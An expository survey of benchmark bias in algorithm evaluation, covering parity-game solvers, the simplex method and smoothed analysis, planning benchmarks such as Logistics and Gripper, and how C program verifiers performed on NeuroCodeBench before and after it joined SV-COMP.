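People who compared solvers often used random games, which are easy to generate in any size. They are extremely unlikely to contain Friedmann's counter. Take a random game with 500 positions, and consider one position of the counter that needs two particular arrows. It could be any of the 500, but each has the right pair of arrows with a probability of at most about $2/500^2$. Every such position therefore multiplies the expected number of copies of the counter by 1/250 or less. A ten-bit counter has at least 20 of them, $d$ and $e$ for each bit, so the expected number of copies is at most about

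$$\left(\frac{1}{250}\right)^{20}\approx 10^{-48},$$

even if the priorities and owners don't matter. This excludes only copies of one design, and random games might be hard for some other reason.

Experiments suggest that nearly all random parity games are easy. *Fatal Attractors in Parity Games* (2014) tested psolB, a partial solver that runs in polynomial time but may leave some positions undecided. On 1.6 million random games with 500 positions each, it failed to finish only 4,534, or 0.3%, and took 22 milliseconds on average. All but five of the failures were among games with one to five arrows per position. On games generated with the same program and parameters, the solver in *Winning Cores in Parity Games* (2016) left only 295 of 1.6 million unfinished. *Solving Random Parity Games in Polynomial Time* (2020) proves that large random games with enough arrows per position can, with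 high probability, be solved in polynomial time.

As with Goldberg's random formulas, these tests mostly sampled instances that a limited method could solve. The games it left unfinished may be more informative than the other 99.7%, but an experimenter who uses only dense games won't find any unfinished ones.

Jeroen Keiren collected parity games from the literature so that researchers could test solvers on more than random ones. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarks for Parity Games (extended version)* (2014), he includes random games because evaluations typically use them, but he expects their structure to differ from that of the other games. He calls them "unlikely to give insights" into performance on practical problems. *Fatal Attractors in Parity Games* makes the same point about its own experiment, which it uses only to check how often the partial solver finishes.

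Random games stayed in use. *Oink* (2018), an evaluation of modern solvers, used 313 model-checking games and 216 equivalence-checking games from Keiren's collection, plus 420 random games, which made up 44% of the total. It notes that the solvers finished only a few more games within the 15-minute time limit than they would have in 10 minutes, so the remaining games may be far out of reach.

### Zielonka's algorithm and the quasi-polynomial methods

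Zielonka's algorithm, which dates from the 1990s, is recursive. Suppose the largest priority in a game is even. The algorithm finds all positions from which Even can force the token to a position with that priority, sets them aside and solves the rest as a smaller game. If Odd wins nothing there, Even wins the whole game. If Odd wins some positions, the algorithm removes them, along with all others from which Odd can force the token to them, and solves what is left of the original game. Each game can thus lead to two smaller ones, so the work can double at each level of recursion. On many practical games, the second recursive call is unnecessary or covers only a small remainder.

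Friedmann found exponential inputs for this algorithm too, but they contain only a polynomial number of different subgames, so a version that stores its results can solve them quickly. Benerecetti and colleagues then built a family that takes exponential time even when results are stored. A newer method, tangle learning, solved all the published hard families in polynomial time, and nobody had published any bad inputs for one variant of another method, priority promotion. *A Parity Game Tale of Two Counters* describes these results and adds a family, Two Counters, that makes all of these methods take exponential time. A solver's success on every known hard family was therefore weak evidence about its worst case, since those families had been designed to be hard for other solvers.

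In 2017, Cristian Calude and colleagues found a method with a much better guarantee. It recognises a winning play from a record of about $\log_2 n$ entries, each a priority, without storing the whole play. With $d$ priorities there are about $d^{\log_2 n}=n^{\log_2 d}$ possible records. Attaching a record to every position turns the parity game into a larger game in which a player only has to reach a goal, and such games are easy to solve. The resulting bound is roughly $n^{\log_2 d+6}$, which researchers call quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only slowly.

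For a game with 1,000 positions and 16 priorities, the quasi-polynomial bound is $1000^{10}=10^{30}$ steps. That is far less than $2^{1000}$, but it doesn't guarantee that a program will finish in a reasonable time. On benchmark games, quasi-polynomial solvers have often been slower than Zielonka's algorithm, which takes exponential time in the worst case. They may have to work through many records on a game that Zielonka's algorithm solves in a few recursive calls. Users have good reason to prefer Zielonka's algorithm if their games resemble the benchmarks, but not if they expect games like Two Counters.

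### The simplex method and small random changes

One could argue that contrived inputs don't matter, and the history of the simplex method supports this. The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints, such as maximizing profit with limited materials. The points that satisfy the constraints form a solid with flat sides. The method starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner, using a pivot rule to choose among the edges. Industry has relied on it since the late 1940s.

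In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of distorted cubes that defeats the usual pivot rule. In two dimensions, the task is to maximise $x_2$ subject to

$$0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad \varepsilon x_1\le x_2\le 1-\varepsilon x_1,$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$, such as 1/4. The corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,\varepsilon)$, $(1,1-\varepsilon)$ and $(0,1)$. A path through them in this order improves $x_2$ at every step, although a single edge leads from the first corner to the last. Further dimensions follow the same pattern. The cube then has $2^n$ corners, and in a suitably scaled version the usual rule visits all of them.

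Strategy improvement is closely related to the simplex method. A strategy corresponds to a corner of the feasible region, and a switch to a move along an edge. *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) explains that if a bad game for strategy improvement can be turned into a linear program, it is also a bad input for the simplex method. Researchers used such games to show that several well-known pivot rules are not polynomial, including two that choose edges at random. Disser, Loho and colleagues proved further lower bounds of this kind in 2026.

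Yet none of this kept people from using the simplex method, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a convincing explanation in the early 2000s. In their smoothed analysis, an opponent first picks the worst linear program $x$, with numbers scaled to about 1. Independent random noise $g$ of size $\sigma$ then changes every number slightly. The cost is the expected running time $T$ for the worst choice:

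$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_g\left[T(x+\sigma g)\right].$$

Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this running time is polynomial in the size of the program and in $1/\sigma$. This is much stronger than a result about the average over random inputs, because it covers the neighborhood of every input, including the Klee-Minty cube. With 20 dimensions and $\varepsilon=1/4$, the first step along the cube's long path raises the objective by only $4^{-19}$, or about 4 in a trillion. Noise of a billionth is hundreds of times larger, so it destroys the cube's delicate structure.

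The argument works when the numbers are measurements or estimates, such as travel times or demand forecasts. These numbers already contain noise that nobody controls exactly, and an answer for slightly different numbers is just as useful.

A parity game contains no such numbers. Each arrow is either present or absent, and a priority of 3 can't become 3.001. Turning the game into a mean-payoff game replaces the priorities with numerical payoffs, and Even then wants the long-run average payoff to be positive. In a game with $n$ positions, priority $p$ becomes the payoff $(-n)^p$, so that one large priority outweighs all smaller ones on a loop. For 1,000 positions and priorities from 0 to 10, the largest payoff is $10^{30}$. Noise of a billionth of that is $10^{21}$, as large as the payoff for priority 7, so it outweighs priorities 0 to 6 and can change the winner. To be certain of preserving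 the winner, the noise must be smaller than about $10^{-30}$ of the largest payoff. With $\sigma$ that small, a bound that is polynomial in $1/\sigma$ allows $10^{30}$ steps or more.

Even where smoothing makes sense, it doesn't guarantee that a method will be fast. Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that Howard's policy iteration, a form of strategy improvement for one player against chance, can still take more than polynomial time after random changes to the payoffs.

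The definition also assumes that noise is added after the opponent chooses the input. Someone who submits a program to a checker controls every bit of the file, and no noise is added afterwards. The checker could randomly change the program before checking it, but a "safe" verdict would then apply to a different program.

A linear programming solver can add the noise itself. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes small changes to the bounds or costs as a standard trick in practical simplex programs, and reports a proof that simplex methods with changed bounds run in polynomial time. Someone who designs a bad linear program can't foresee this noise, so the defence can work even against deliberately bad inputs. It requires a problem whose answer still holds after small changes or is easy to correct afterwards. Random choices inside the algorithm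 are a weaker substitute, as the two random pivot rules show.

### Polynomial algorithms in 2026

According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had published quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games, mean-payoff games and stochastic games, which add chance moves, by 7 October 2026. In November, Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in stochastic games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both see everything.

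This implies that parity games can also be solved in polynomial time, because they translate into mean-payoff games as above, and mean-payoff games are stochastic games without chance moves. It hardly matters which standard version of stochastic games the algorithm solves, since Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) proved in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* that the main ones are equivalent up to polynomial factors. Mu-calculus model checking is then polynomial in the number of system states. For the pipelines with $10^{29}$ states, however, the game is too large for a program to write down.

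OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that any two corners of a linear program are joined by a path whose length is polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. So no pivot rule can make the simplex method run in polynomial time if the method visits only exact corners. Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance, because the smallest counterexample has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and real simplex programs don't keep to exact corners.

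Strategy improvement doesn't have this obstacle, since $k$ well-chosen switches always suffice. But Friedmann's theorem is about the rule for choosing those switches, and with the standard rule the algorithm still takes exponentially many rounds on the counter games.

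## Planning programs and the shape of competition problems

Franco and Paull proved how easy Goldberg's random formulas were, but researchers can rarely do the same for realistic benchmarks. The benchmarks for planning programs are a partial exception. A planning program, or planner, looks for a sequence of actions, such as a schedule for a fleet of trucks, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2005) examined 30 common types of planning problem and proved that 12 of them have a structure that suits the search method of FF, one of the most successful planners of the time.

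### A delivery as a planning task

A planning task has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true. Each action has a precondition (facts that must hold before the action), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). Suppose a van and parcel A are in town 1, parcel B is in town 2, and the parcels have to change places. There are three kinds of actions:

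| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive from x to y | van at x | van at y | van at x |
| Load p at x | van at x, p at x | p in van | p at x |
| Unload p at x | van at x, p in van | p at x | p in van |

The shortest plan has six actions: load A, drive to town 2, unload A, load B, drive back, unload B. The van can be in two places and each parcel in three, so there are only 18 states. With ten towns and 20 parcels there are $10\times 11^{20}$ states, or about $7\times10^{21}$, too many for a planner to list. Tasks with the same kinds of actions but different numbers of objects form a domain, which is an instance family.

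A model checker searches the same kind of graph. If the goal is a bad state, a plan is a counterexample, and proving that no plan exists proves safety. Two of Hoffmann's 30 domains, Dining-Philosophers and Optical-Telegraph, come from model checking. The goal in both is a deadlock, in which every process is stuck waiting for another.

### Ignoring the delete lists

Planners use heuristics, functions that estimate how many more actions are needed to reach the goal from a given state. The most successful heuristics of the early 2000s were based on the delete relaxation, which ignores actions' delete lists. Normally an action $a$ turns state $s$ into $(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a))\cup \mathrm{add}(a)$. In the relaxation it gives $s\cup \mathrm{add}(a)$, so facts never become false.

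After one drive, the relaxed van is in both towns at once, so it can load A, drive to town 2, unload A, load B, and unload B in town 1 without driving back. The shortest relaxed plan has five actions, one fewer than the real plan. Hoffmann writes $h^+(s)$ for the length of the shortest relaxed plan from state $s$. Computing $h^+(s)$ exactly is NP-hard, but a program can find some relaxed plan in polynomial time. FF uses the length of such a plan as its estimate.

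FF then uses a method called enforced hill-climbing:

1. Starting from the current state, look at all states one action away, then two actions away, and so on, until one has a lower estimate.
2. Move to that state and forget the others.
3. Repeat until the estimate is zero.

Along the six-action plan, $h^+$ takes the values 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Only the first drive fails to lower it, and there the search has to look two actions ahead. If every state allows 20 actions, looking two ahead means examining at most about 400 states, but looking 12 ahead can mean examining $4\times10^{15}$.

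The method has difficulty in three situations. On a large plateau, all nearby states have the same estimate. In a local minimum, the estimate has to rise before it can fall. For example, to move a stack of blocks onto another block, a robot arm must first take the whole stack apart, and $h^+$ rises as it does so. The worst is an unrecognised dead end, where the goal is unreachable but a relaxed plan still exists. If two aircraft meet nose to nose on a taxiway, a relaxed plan can move them past each other because it always counts the space between them as free.

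### What the 30 domains had in common

Hoffmann's collection of 30 domains contained every domain from the first four international planning competitions (1998 to 2004) and seven others from the literature. Thirteen of the 30 were about transport. For each domain, he proved which of the three obstacles can occur in solvable tasks when the planner uses the ideal heuristic $h^+$.

| Property | Domains |
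| --- | --- |
| No unrecognised dead ends | 24 of 30 |
| Also a fixed limit on the steps needed to escape from a local minimum | 17 |
| Also a fixed limit on the steps needed to escape from a plateau | 12 |

A fixed limit applies to all tasks in the domain, however large. Thirteen of the 17 domains have no local minima. In the last 12, FF's search takes polynomial time if it has $h^+$. In Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities, the search never has to look more than two actions ahead.

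FF's estimate usually behaves like the ideal heuristic. Hoffmann sampled states from random tasks in 20 of the domains, 13 of which have no local minima under $h^+$. In 11 of those 13, FF's estimate hardly ever had to rise on the way to the goal. The exceptions were Grid, which involves fetching keys and opening locks, and the Towers of Hanoi.

The theory also matched FF's performance, which was excellent in 11 of the 12 easiest domains. The exception was Dining-Philosophers, where the proven limit is 31 steps, too high to be of much use. Optical-Telegraph has no fixed limit and was among the hardest domains for FF. These two domains, both from model checking, were harder for FF than simple transport. Two domains are little evidence, especially since their automatic translation into planning tasks was awkward, but they suggest that FF's speed on deliveries is a poor guide to its speed at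 finding deadlocks.

Hoffmann did not design the search around these properties. He writes that "we invented enforced hill-climbing in FF before it became clear" that many benchmarks favour this method, and that the finding surprised him. But methods can come to fit the benchmarks without anyone intending it, because researchers adopt the ones that win. Seven of the 11 general-purpose planners in the 2002 competition used relaxed plans. In 2004, 12 of the 13 planners that didn't have to find shortest plans used relaxed plans.

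Even domains with bad worst cases could look easy, because the competition's instances avoided those cases. In Airport, aircraft could deadlock only near the parking areas. In Assembly, where the task is to build a machine from parts, dead ends require ordering rules that can form a cycle, and all but one of the competition's instances lacked such rules. FF solved the largest of them in under half a second of search, with a 112-step plan.

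Hoffmann also tried a much cruder heuristic, the number of goals not yet achieved. The 12 easiest domains all have fixed limits under this heuristic too. In Logistics, for instance, 12 actions are always enough to deliver one more package. Looking 12 actions ahead is far too slow in practice, so $h^+$ does contribute a lot. Still, much of the ease comes from the tasks themselves, because a planner can achieve one more goal in a few steps, whatever it has done before.

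### A search that doesn't look at the goal

In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012) took this idea further with a search that uses no estimate. Their method, Iterated Width, runs in rounds and examines states in order of their distance from the start. The first round keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. In the second round, it is enough that two facts are true together for the first time, in the third round three facts, and so on. With $n$ possible facts, round $i$ keeps at most about $n^i$ states. The effective width of a task is the number of the round that solves it.

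Lipovetzky and Geffner took tasks from 37 competition domains and split each task with several goals into tasks with one goal each, which gave 37,921 tasks. Averaged over the domains, 37% of these had effective width 1, 51% had width 2, and less than 12% had a larger width. They then compared four search methods, with limits of two hours and two gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 37,921 |
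| --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 8,762 |
| Iterative deepening | 9,010 |
| Iterated Width | 34,627 |
| Best-first search with a delete-relaxation heuristic | 34,849 |

More than half of the tasks, 21,859, came from one domain, Visitall, where every task has width 1. Iterated Width still solved 79% of the remaining tasks. On these benchmarks, a search that only checks for novelty did about as well as one with a heuristic, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence that a heuristic is informative.

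Real benchmark tasks usually have several goals. A second version of the method achieves them one at a time and keeps those already achieved. It solved 21 of 22 tasks in Depots, which combines deliveries with stacking, while the heuristic search solved 11. In NoMystery, a transport domain with limited fuel, each goal by itself has width 2, but the method solved none of the 20 tasks, while the heuristic search solved six. Because the method keeps every goal it achieves, it can fail when achieving one uses up what another needs. Bad states often combine several conditions too, such as two green signals at the same crossing, so results on single goals may make a search for bad states look easier than it is.

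### Finding a plan and proving that none exists

If a system is safe, there is no plan to find. Hoffmann considered only solvable tasks, as the competitions mostly did, and writes that much of his analysis becomes useless for unsolvable ones. When the goal is unreachable, following lower estimates doesn't help, so the heuristic is useful only where it recognises dead ends. Many domains, including Logistics and Blocksworld, have no unsolvable tasks in their standard form. A planner's record on them therefore shows how well it might find bugs, but gives almost no evidence of how well it could prove a system safe.

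Optimal planning comes closer to a safety proof, because a planner that has to return a shortest plan must also prove that no shorter one exists. For each state $s$ it reaches, the standard method, A\*, adds the number of actions taken so far, $g(s)$, to an estimate, $h(s)$, of the number still needed. It has to examine every state for which $g(s)+h(s)$ is less than the length of the shortest plan. One might expect a good enough estimate to leave few such states.

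*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) showed that this isn't so in common benchmark domains. The paper assumed an estimate that is wrong by at most a small constant, which is far better than anything available in most domains. In Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The table shows the minimum number of states A\* has to examine.

| Balls | Shortest plan | Reachable states | Examined, error of 1 | Examined, error of 3 |
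| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 10 | 29 | 68,608 | 34,301 | 68,586 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

In Gripper, the robot can carry the balls in any order, so about half of all reachable states lie on some shortest plan. Even a nearly perfect estimate of the remaining steps can't rule those states out. Two leading optimal planners solved no more than eight of the 20 standard Gripper tasks. FF, which doesn't guarantee shortest plans, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Whether Gripper is an easy benchmark therefore depends on whether the planner has to prove that its plan is shortest.

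Helmert and Röger proved similar results for families of tasks about elevators and stacks of blocks, but did not settle how hard tasks in those domains are on average. Their theorems don't cover planners that use other kinds of information. For example, a planner that treats the balls as interchangeable can solve Gripper tasks of any size in polynomial time, much as symmetry makes the pigeonhole formulas easy.

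Planners based on SAT solvers are better at such proofs, and they won the prize for optimal planning in 2004 and 2006. They ask the solver for a plan with a given number of steps and increase that number until a plan exists, as in bounded model checking. In *Structure and Problem Hardness*, Hoffmann, Gomes and Selman (2007) investigated what makes the last unsatisfiable formula, the one with a single step too few, easy or hard. They proposed the measure

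$$\mathrm{AsymRatio}=\frac{\max_{g}\ \mathrm{cost}(g)}{\mathrm{cost}(\text{all goals together})},$$

where the cost is the length of a shortest plan. In the delivery example, parcel A alone takes three actions, parcel B alone takes four, and both together take six, so the ratio is 4/6. If the ratio is close to 1, a single goal already needs almost all the time, and the solver can concentrate on that goal. If the ratio is close to 0, many cheap goals compete for the same time steps, and the solver may have to go through a large number of combinations.

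Hoffmann and colleagues generated thousands of tasks in each of ten competition domains and compared each task only with others of the same size and optimal plan length. In eight domains, the solver's search tree was significantly smaller at higher ratios in the vast majority of comparisons. In Logistics they found almost no effect, and in Satellite the ratio didn't vary.

They also built a domain in which a traveller must visit certain places on a map. They could move one destination further away and drop another without changing the length of the shortest plan. When every destination is one step from the start, the formula needs exponentially long resolution proofs, because there are too few time steps for the visits, as in the pigeonhole problem. When one destination is as far away as possible, the formula has a strong backdoor whose size grows only logarithmically with the size of the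 map. The two formulas differ only in the content of a single clause.

The measure is hard to apply to a new system because computing it exactly requires solving planning tasks. It is also easy to manipulate, since replacing all goals with one equivalent goal raises the ratio to about 1 without making the task any easier. Hoffmann and colleagues reply that any heuristic can be manipulated and that theirs is often informative in the domains people try to solve. This is a fair defence of using the measure to explain benchmark results, but not of using it to predict a checker's speed on unfamiliar systems.

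### Small random tasks

*Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (Rintanen, 2004) showed that a task with only 40 true/false variables can be very hard, although FF and similar planners handled some competition tasks with thousands. Rintanen generated random tasks in which every action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse the value of every variable. As the number of actions per variable increases, the share of tasks that have a plan rises from almost none to almost all. The hard tasks occur around this change, as in random 3-SAT.

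Rintanen compared FF and LPG, two planners that rely on local search, with a planner based on a SAT solver, allowing ten minutes per task. With 20 variables, FF solved nearly all tasks that had a plan. With 40 variables, it solved only 4.3% as many of the hardest tasks as the SAT-based planner did. Even with six actions per variable, where tasks are very easy, it solved only about 90% as many.

Rintanen attributes the difference to what happens when the heuristic stops helping. FF then has to go through states one at a time, and 40 variables allow about $10^{12}$ of them. A SAT solver can instead infer that a variable can't have a certain value at a certain time, which rules out many plans at once. In the accompanying talk, he pointed out that simple specialised programs can solve almost all the standard benchmarks in polynomial time. Competition organisers had made tasks "difficult" by adding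 packages and aircraft, which raised the totals to more than 2,000 variables and 40,000 actions but left the underlying structure the same.

Random tasks may resemble real ones even less than the benchmarks do. Rintanen suggests that hard practical problems may look random once a solver has simplified away their surface structure, but he leaves the question open. His SAT-based planner was comparable in speed on the standard benchmarks to planners built for them, so it is not specialized for random tasks. The experiment therefore shows that FF's success depended on structure that the SAT-based planner needed much less, but it does not predict how FF would do on a given real system.

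Benchmark tasks can also fall between random and realistic. In *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions*, Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues (2014) turned hard instances of well-known NP-complete problems into navigation and scheduling tasks, both common parts of practical planning. Difficulty grew exponentially with size, even at very small sizes, and leading planners differed significantly on these tasks. Rieffel and colleagues recommend such families as a complement to benchmarks from real applications.

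### How the choice of domains affects rankings

Even among existing benchmarks, the result of a comparison can depend on which ones are chosen. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) ran 13 versions of seven planners on 2,057 problems, allowing 30 minutes for each. They then drew ten random samples of domains and ranked the planners on each one.

With five domains per sample, the same planner ranked higher in all ten samples for only 27% of the 78 pairs. With 30 domains, about half of the collection, this rose to 56%, but 22% of the pairs still had at least a 30% chance of changing order. So a researcher who tests a new planner on a handful of domains could easily reach a different conclusion with another handful.

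Researchers also did not choose their test problems at random. Of the 12 papers on improving classical planners at a major conference in 2000, 11 used Logistics, which Hoffmann later placed among the easiest domains. Howe and Dahlman called for better benchmarks and for research into which problem features affect which planners, though they did not accuse anyone of picking favourable problems.

### Are the benchmarks realistic?

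A developer could reply that this kind of structure is worth exploiting because real tasks have it. Trucks can usually drive back, and a parcel delivery firm doesn't need a planner that excels at random tasks. The reply is strongest for Airport. The competition's instances had no deadlocks, which was realistic because real airports make aircraft follow standard routes that avoid them.

But Logistics leaves out much of what makes real transport difficult. Hoffmann's results for related domains show how much depends on a few details:

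| Domain | Main features | Unrecognised dead ends | Steps needed to escape from a local minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics | direct trips between any two places, no fuel | none | no local minima |
| Zenotravel | aircraft that can always refuel | none | at most 2 |
| Driverlog | road maps, and trucks that need drivers | none | no fixed limit |
| Mystery | road maps, and fuel that nobody can replace | possible | no fixed limit |

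All four are clearly about deliveries, but they range from the easiest class to the hardest. Howe and Dahlman also cite a factory scheduling study, co-authored by Howe, in which performance on standard benchmarks did not carry over to problems with realistic structure. "Realistic" is therefore too broad a description to justify trusting a planner. A user would need to know whether actions can be undone and whether resources can run out.

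The reply is even weaker for safety checking. An airport planner benefits from routes that prevent deadlocks, but a checker has to handle designs in which the engineers may have failed to prevent them. Faulty designs can also take longer to check, as the faulty model of TCAS II did.

By 2025, researchers were using language models to exploit the structure of individual domains. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp had models write several heuristics for each domain as short Python programs, and kept the one that worked best on a set of training tasks. On unseen tasks from the same domains, which included Blocksworld and Miconic, the chosen heuristics solved many more than general-purpose ones such as FF's. This is good evidence that the heuristics work on larger tasks from the same domains, but not that they would help in a domain for which no model has written one. A bad heuristic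 can't make the planner return an invalid plan, because the planner still applies the real actions, including their delete lists. Even a good heuristic mainly helps the planner find plans rather than prove that none exist.

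## C program verifiers before and after a benchmark became public

Verifiers for C programs allow a before-and-after comparison that is hard to make for planners, which developed side by side with their benchmarks. In 2023, researchers published a set of instances on which leading verifiers gave more wrong answers than right ones. Within months, the field's main competition included the set, and developers could adapt their tools to it.

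### A competition with public instances

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has taken place every year since 2012. A typical instance is a C program that must never call a certain error function. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the latest edition had 36,402 C instances, all in a public repository. During a training phase, teams submit their tools, the organisers run them and share the results, and the teams fix bugs and submit again. The organisers freeze the instances about two weeks before this phase ends. In 2026 they ran the tools 7.5 million times during training, about seven times the number of runs needed to complete the competition once.

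This openness has advantages. C is complicated, and without a trial run many tools would fail for reasons unrelated to their methods. Teams also find mistakes in the instances. But the final score measures the performance of a tool whose developers have already seen every instance.

### Neural networks as C code

Specialised neural network verifiers usually treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the device that runs it rounds after every operation. For example, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x\approx15.00000286$. At the second point, $1+x$ lies halfway between two numbers that the computer can store, and rounding up makes the denominator slightly too large. A verifier for C programs can account for this rounding because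 it examines the code that will run.

To test such verifiers, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) created *NeuroCodeBench*, a set of 607 instances in plain C, 293 safe and 314 unsafe. They range from single mathematical functions to 32 small networks. The ground truth came from mathematical arguments, from trying every possible 32-bit input, or from a competition for neural network verifiers. The team kept an unsafe instance from the competition only if it could reproduce the counterexample.

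The team ran six leading verifiers from SV-COMP 2023 for up to 900 seconds per instance. Together they gave 663 right answers and 768 wrong ones. The best, ESBMC, gave 255 right answers, fewer than a program that always answers "unsafe" would have given. About half of the missing answers were timeouts on the larger networks.

Ten of the instances later turned out to have faults, such as a reversed inequality sign, but ten is far too few to explain hundreds of wrong verdicts.

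### Missing mathematical functions

The main cause involved math.h, the standard library that gives C programs functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent. Many networks use these functions. The library's code is not in the program file, so a verifier needs its own description of each function. The C standard doesn't fully determine what that description should be, because it leaves the accuracy of these functions to whoever implements them.

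In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) examined how eight verifiers deal with the gap. 2LS gives up when it finds certain function names, and CPAchecker reports an error. CBMC lets most of these functions return any number, sometimes within a range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine.

CBMC's approach is reasonable for proving safety, because if a property holds whatever the function returns, it also holds for the true value. But it can produce counterexamples that could not occur in a real run. For instance, the verifier could wrongly refute the claim that the hyperbolic tangent never decreases by letting it return 0.9 at 1 and 0.1 at 2.

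The team then added the source code of an actual maths library to the files. CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their numbers of right verdicts barely changed. This is strong evidence that missing functions were the main problem for these two tools. CBMC also had some other problem, since it gave 24 wrong verdicts on networks that don't call the library. But with the extra code, PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and UAutomizer no longer reached a verdict on any instance.

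### The same tools a year later

NeuroCodeBench became part of the public instances in time for SV-COMP 2024. Manino and colleagues call the difference between the results before and after stark, and tool developers told them informally that they had fixed many of the errors in direct response.

The 2025 study also ran the 2024 versions of the tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 instances: the original 607, with corrections, and 305 new ones. The table shows these results alongside those from 2023.

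| Verifier | 2023 test, right | 2023 test, wrong | 2024 versions on 2.0, right | 2024 versions on 2.0, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESBMC | 255 | 177 | 162 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 224 | 383 | 49 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 30 | 69 | 37 | 0 |
| CBMC | 111 | 76 | 371 | 121 |
| Pinaka | 36 | 57 | 115 | 82 |
| UAutomizer | 7 | 6 | 36 | 12 |

The instances and memory limits differ between the two tests, so small changes mean little. But ESBMC, PeSCo and CPAchecker went from 629 wrong verdicts to 10, on a larger set. Their right verdicts also fell, from 509 to 248, so much of the improvement came from giving no answer where they had previously given a wrong one. SV-COMP's scoring encourages this, since it deducts 32 points for a false safe verdict and awards two for a correct one.

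The other three tools gave more wrong verdicts than before. At least 61 of CBMC's wrong verdicts were on instances that had been public since 2023. Publishing a benchmark lets developers repair their tools, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

Manino and colleagues also ran old and new versions of ESBMC on the 912 instances. They help develop ESBMC but did not change it for the study.

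| SV-COMP edition | Right | False safe verdicts | Wrong "unsafe" | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 | 719 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 | 619 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 | 623 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

The 2022 version called half of the unsafe programs safe because of a programming mistake in k-induction, a method for extending a proof about the first $k$ steps to runs of any length. Someone who counted only correct answers would miss this and see a breakthrough in 2022 and a collapse in 2024. The mistake went unnoticed through two editions of SV-COMP, the second with more than 23,000 C instances, until NeuroCodeBench exposed it.

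Under SV-COMP's scoring rules, and assuming that every correct answer counts, the 2023 version would have scored −7,299 on these instances. The 2024 version would have scored 238, although it solved 274 fewer instances.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark, which the team prepared for SV-COMP 2026, had a smaller effect. ESBMC's ten false safe verdicts from 2025 disappeared, but so did half of its correct answers. According to Beyer and Strejček's list of participants, five of the eight verifiers in the study, including CBMC and Pinaka, no longer had an active team in the 2026 competition. This probably limited the effect, because nobody was responding to the new instances for those tools. There were also fewer wrong verdicts left to remove.

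### Real improvement or repair of the visible files?

The drop in wrong verdicts could mean that the tools became more reliable in general. Correcting k-induction, for example, should help with any program that contains loops. But developers could also have patched their tools for the functions and file formats in the public set, which would do little for other programs.

Testing the tools on new instances of the same kind can distinguish these explanations. The 305 instances added in version 2.0 are nearly such a test, because the 2024 tools predate their release. If developers had only patched their tools for the cases already public, the tools should again give wrong verdicts on the new ones.

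ESBMC made no mistakes on the 204 instances in two new categories of networks, and solved 32 of them. It also made none on 86 instances about single layers, 72 of which were new, and solved 72 of the 86. CPAchecker made no mistakes on the new instances either, but it solved none of the 204. PeSCo fits the less flattering explanation. It gave no wrong verdicts in any of the older categories, but it answered "safe" for ten networks in a new category, all ten of which were unsafe.

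So at least part of the improvement was real, but the tools improved much more in reliability than in what they can prove. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave no answer on 82% of the instances. The test was also not fully independent for ESBMC, since the people who wrote the new instances work on it and may have had similar problems in mind when they repaired it. The repair didn't last, and the 2025 version again reported unsafe programs as safe.

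Comparing results on the new and old instances can't show whether developers had tuned their tools to solve more of the old ones. ESBMC solved 32 of the 204 new network instances but only 6 of the 507 older ones, the opposite of what such tuning would produce. However, the new categories contain more networks small enough for ESBMC to handle, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Whole networks

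Size remained the biggest obstacle. On average, the eight verifiers solved 42% of the instances about single layers, 25% of those about activation functions and 16% of those about mathematical functions. The rate was below 10% in every category of whole networks:

| Networks | Instances | Average share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited sensitivity to input changes | 108 | 9.8% |
| Logical formulas written as networks | 96 | 7.6% |
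| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% |
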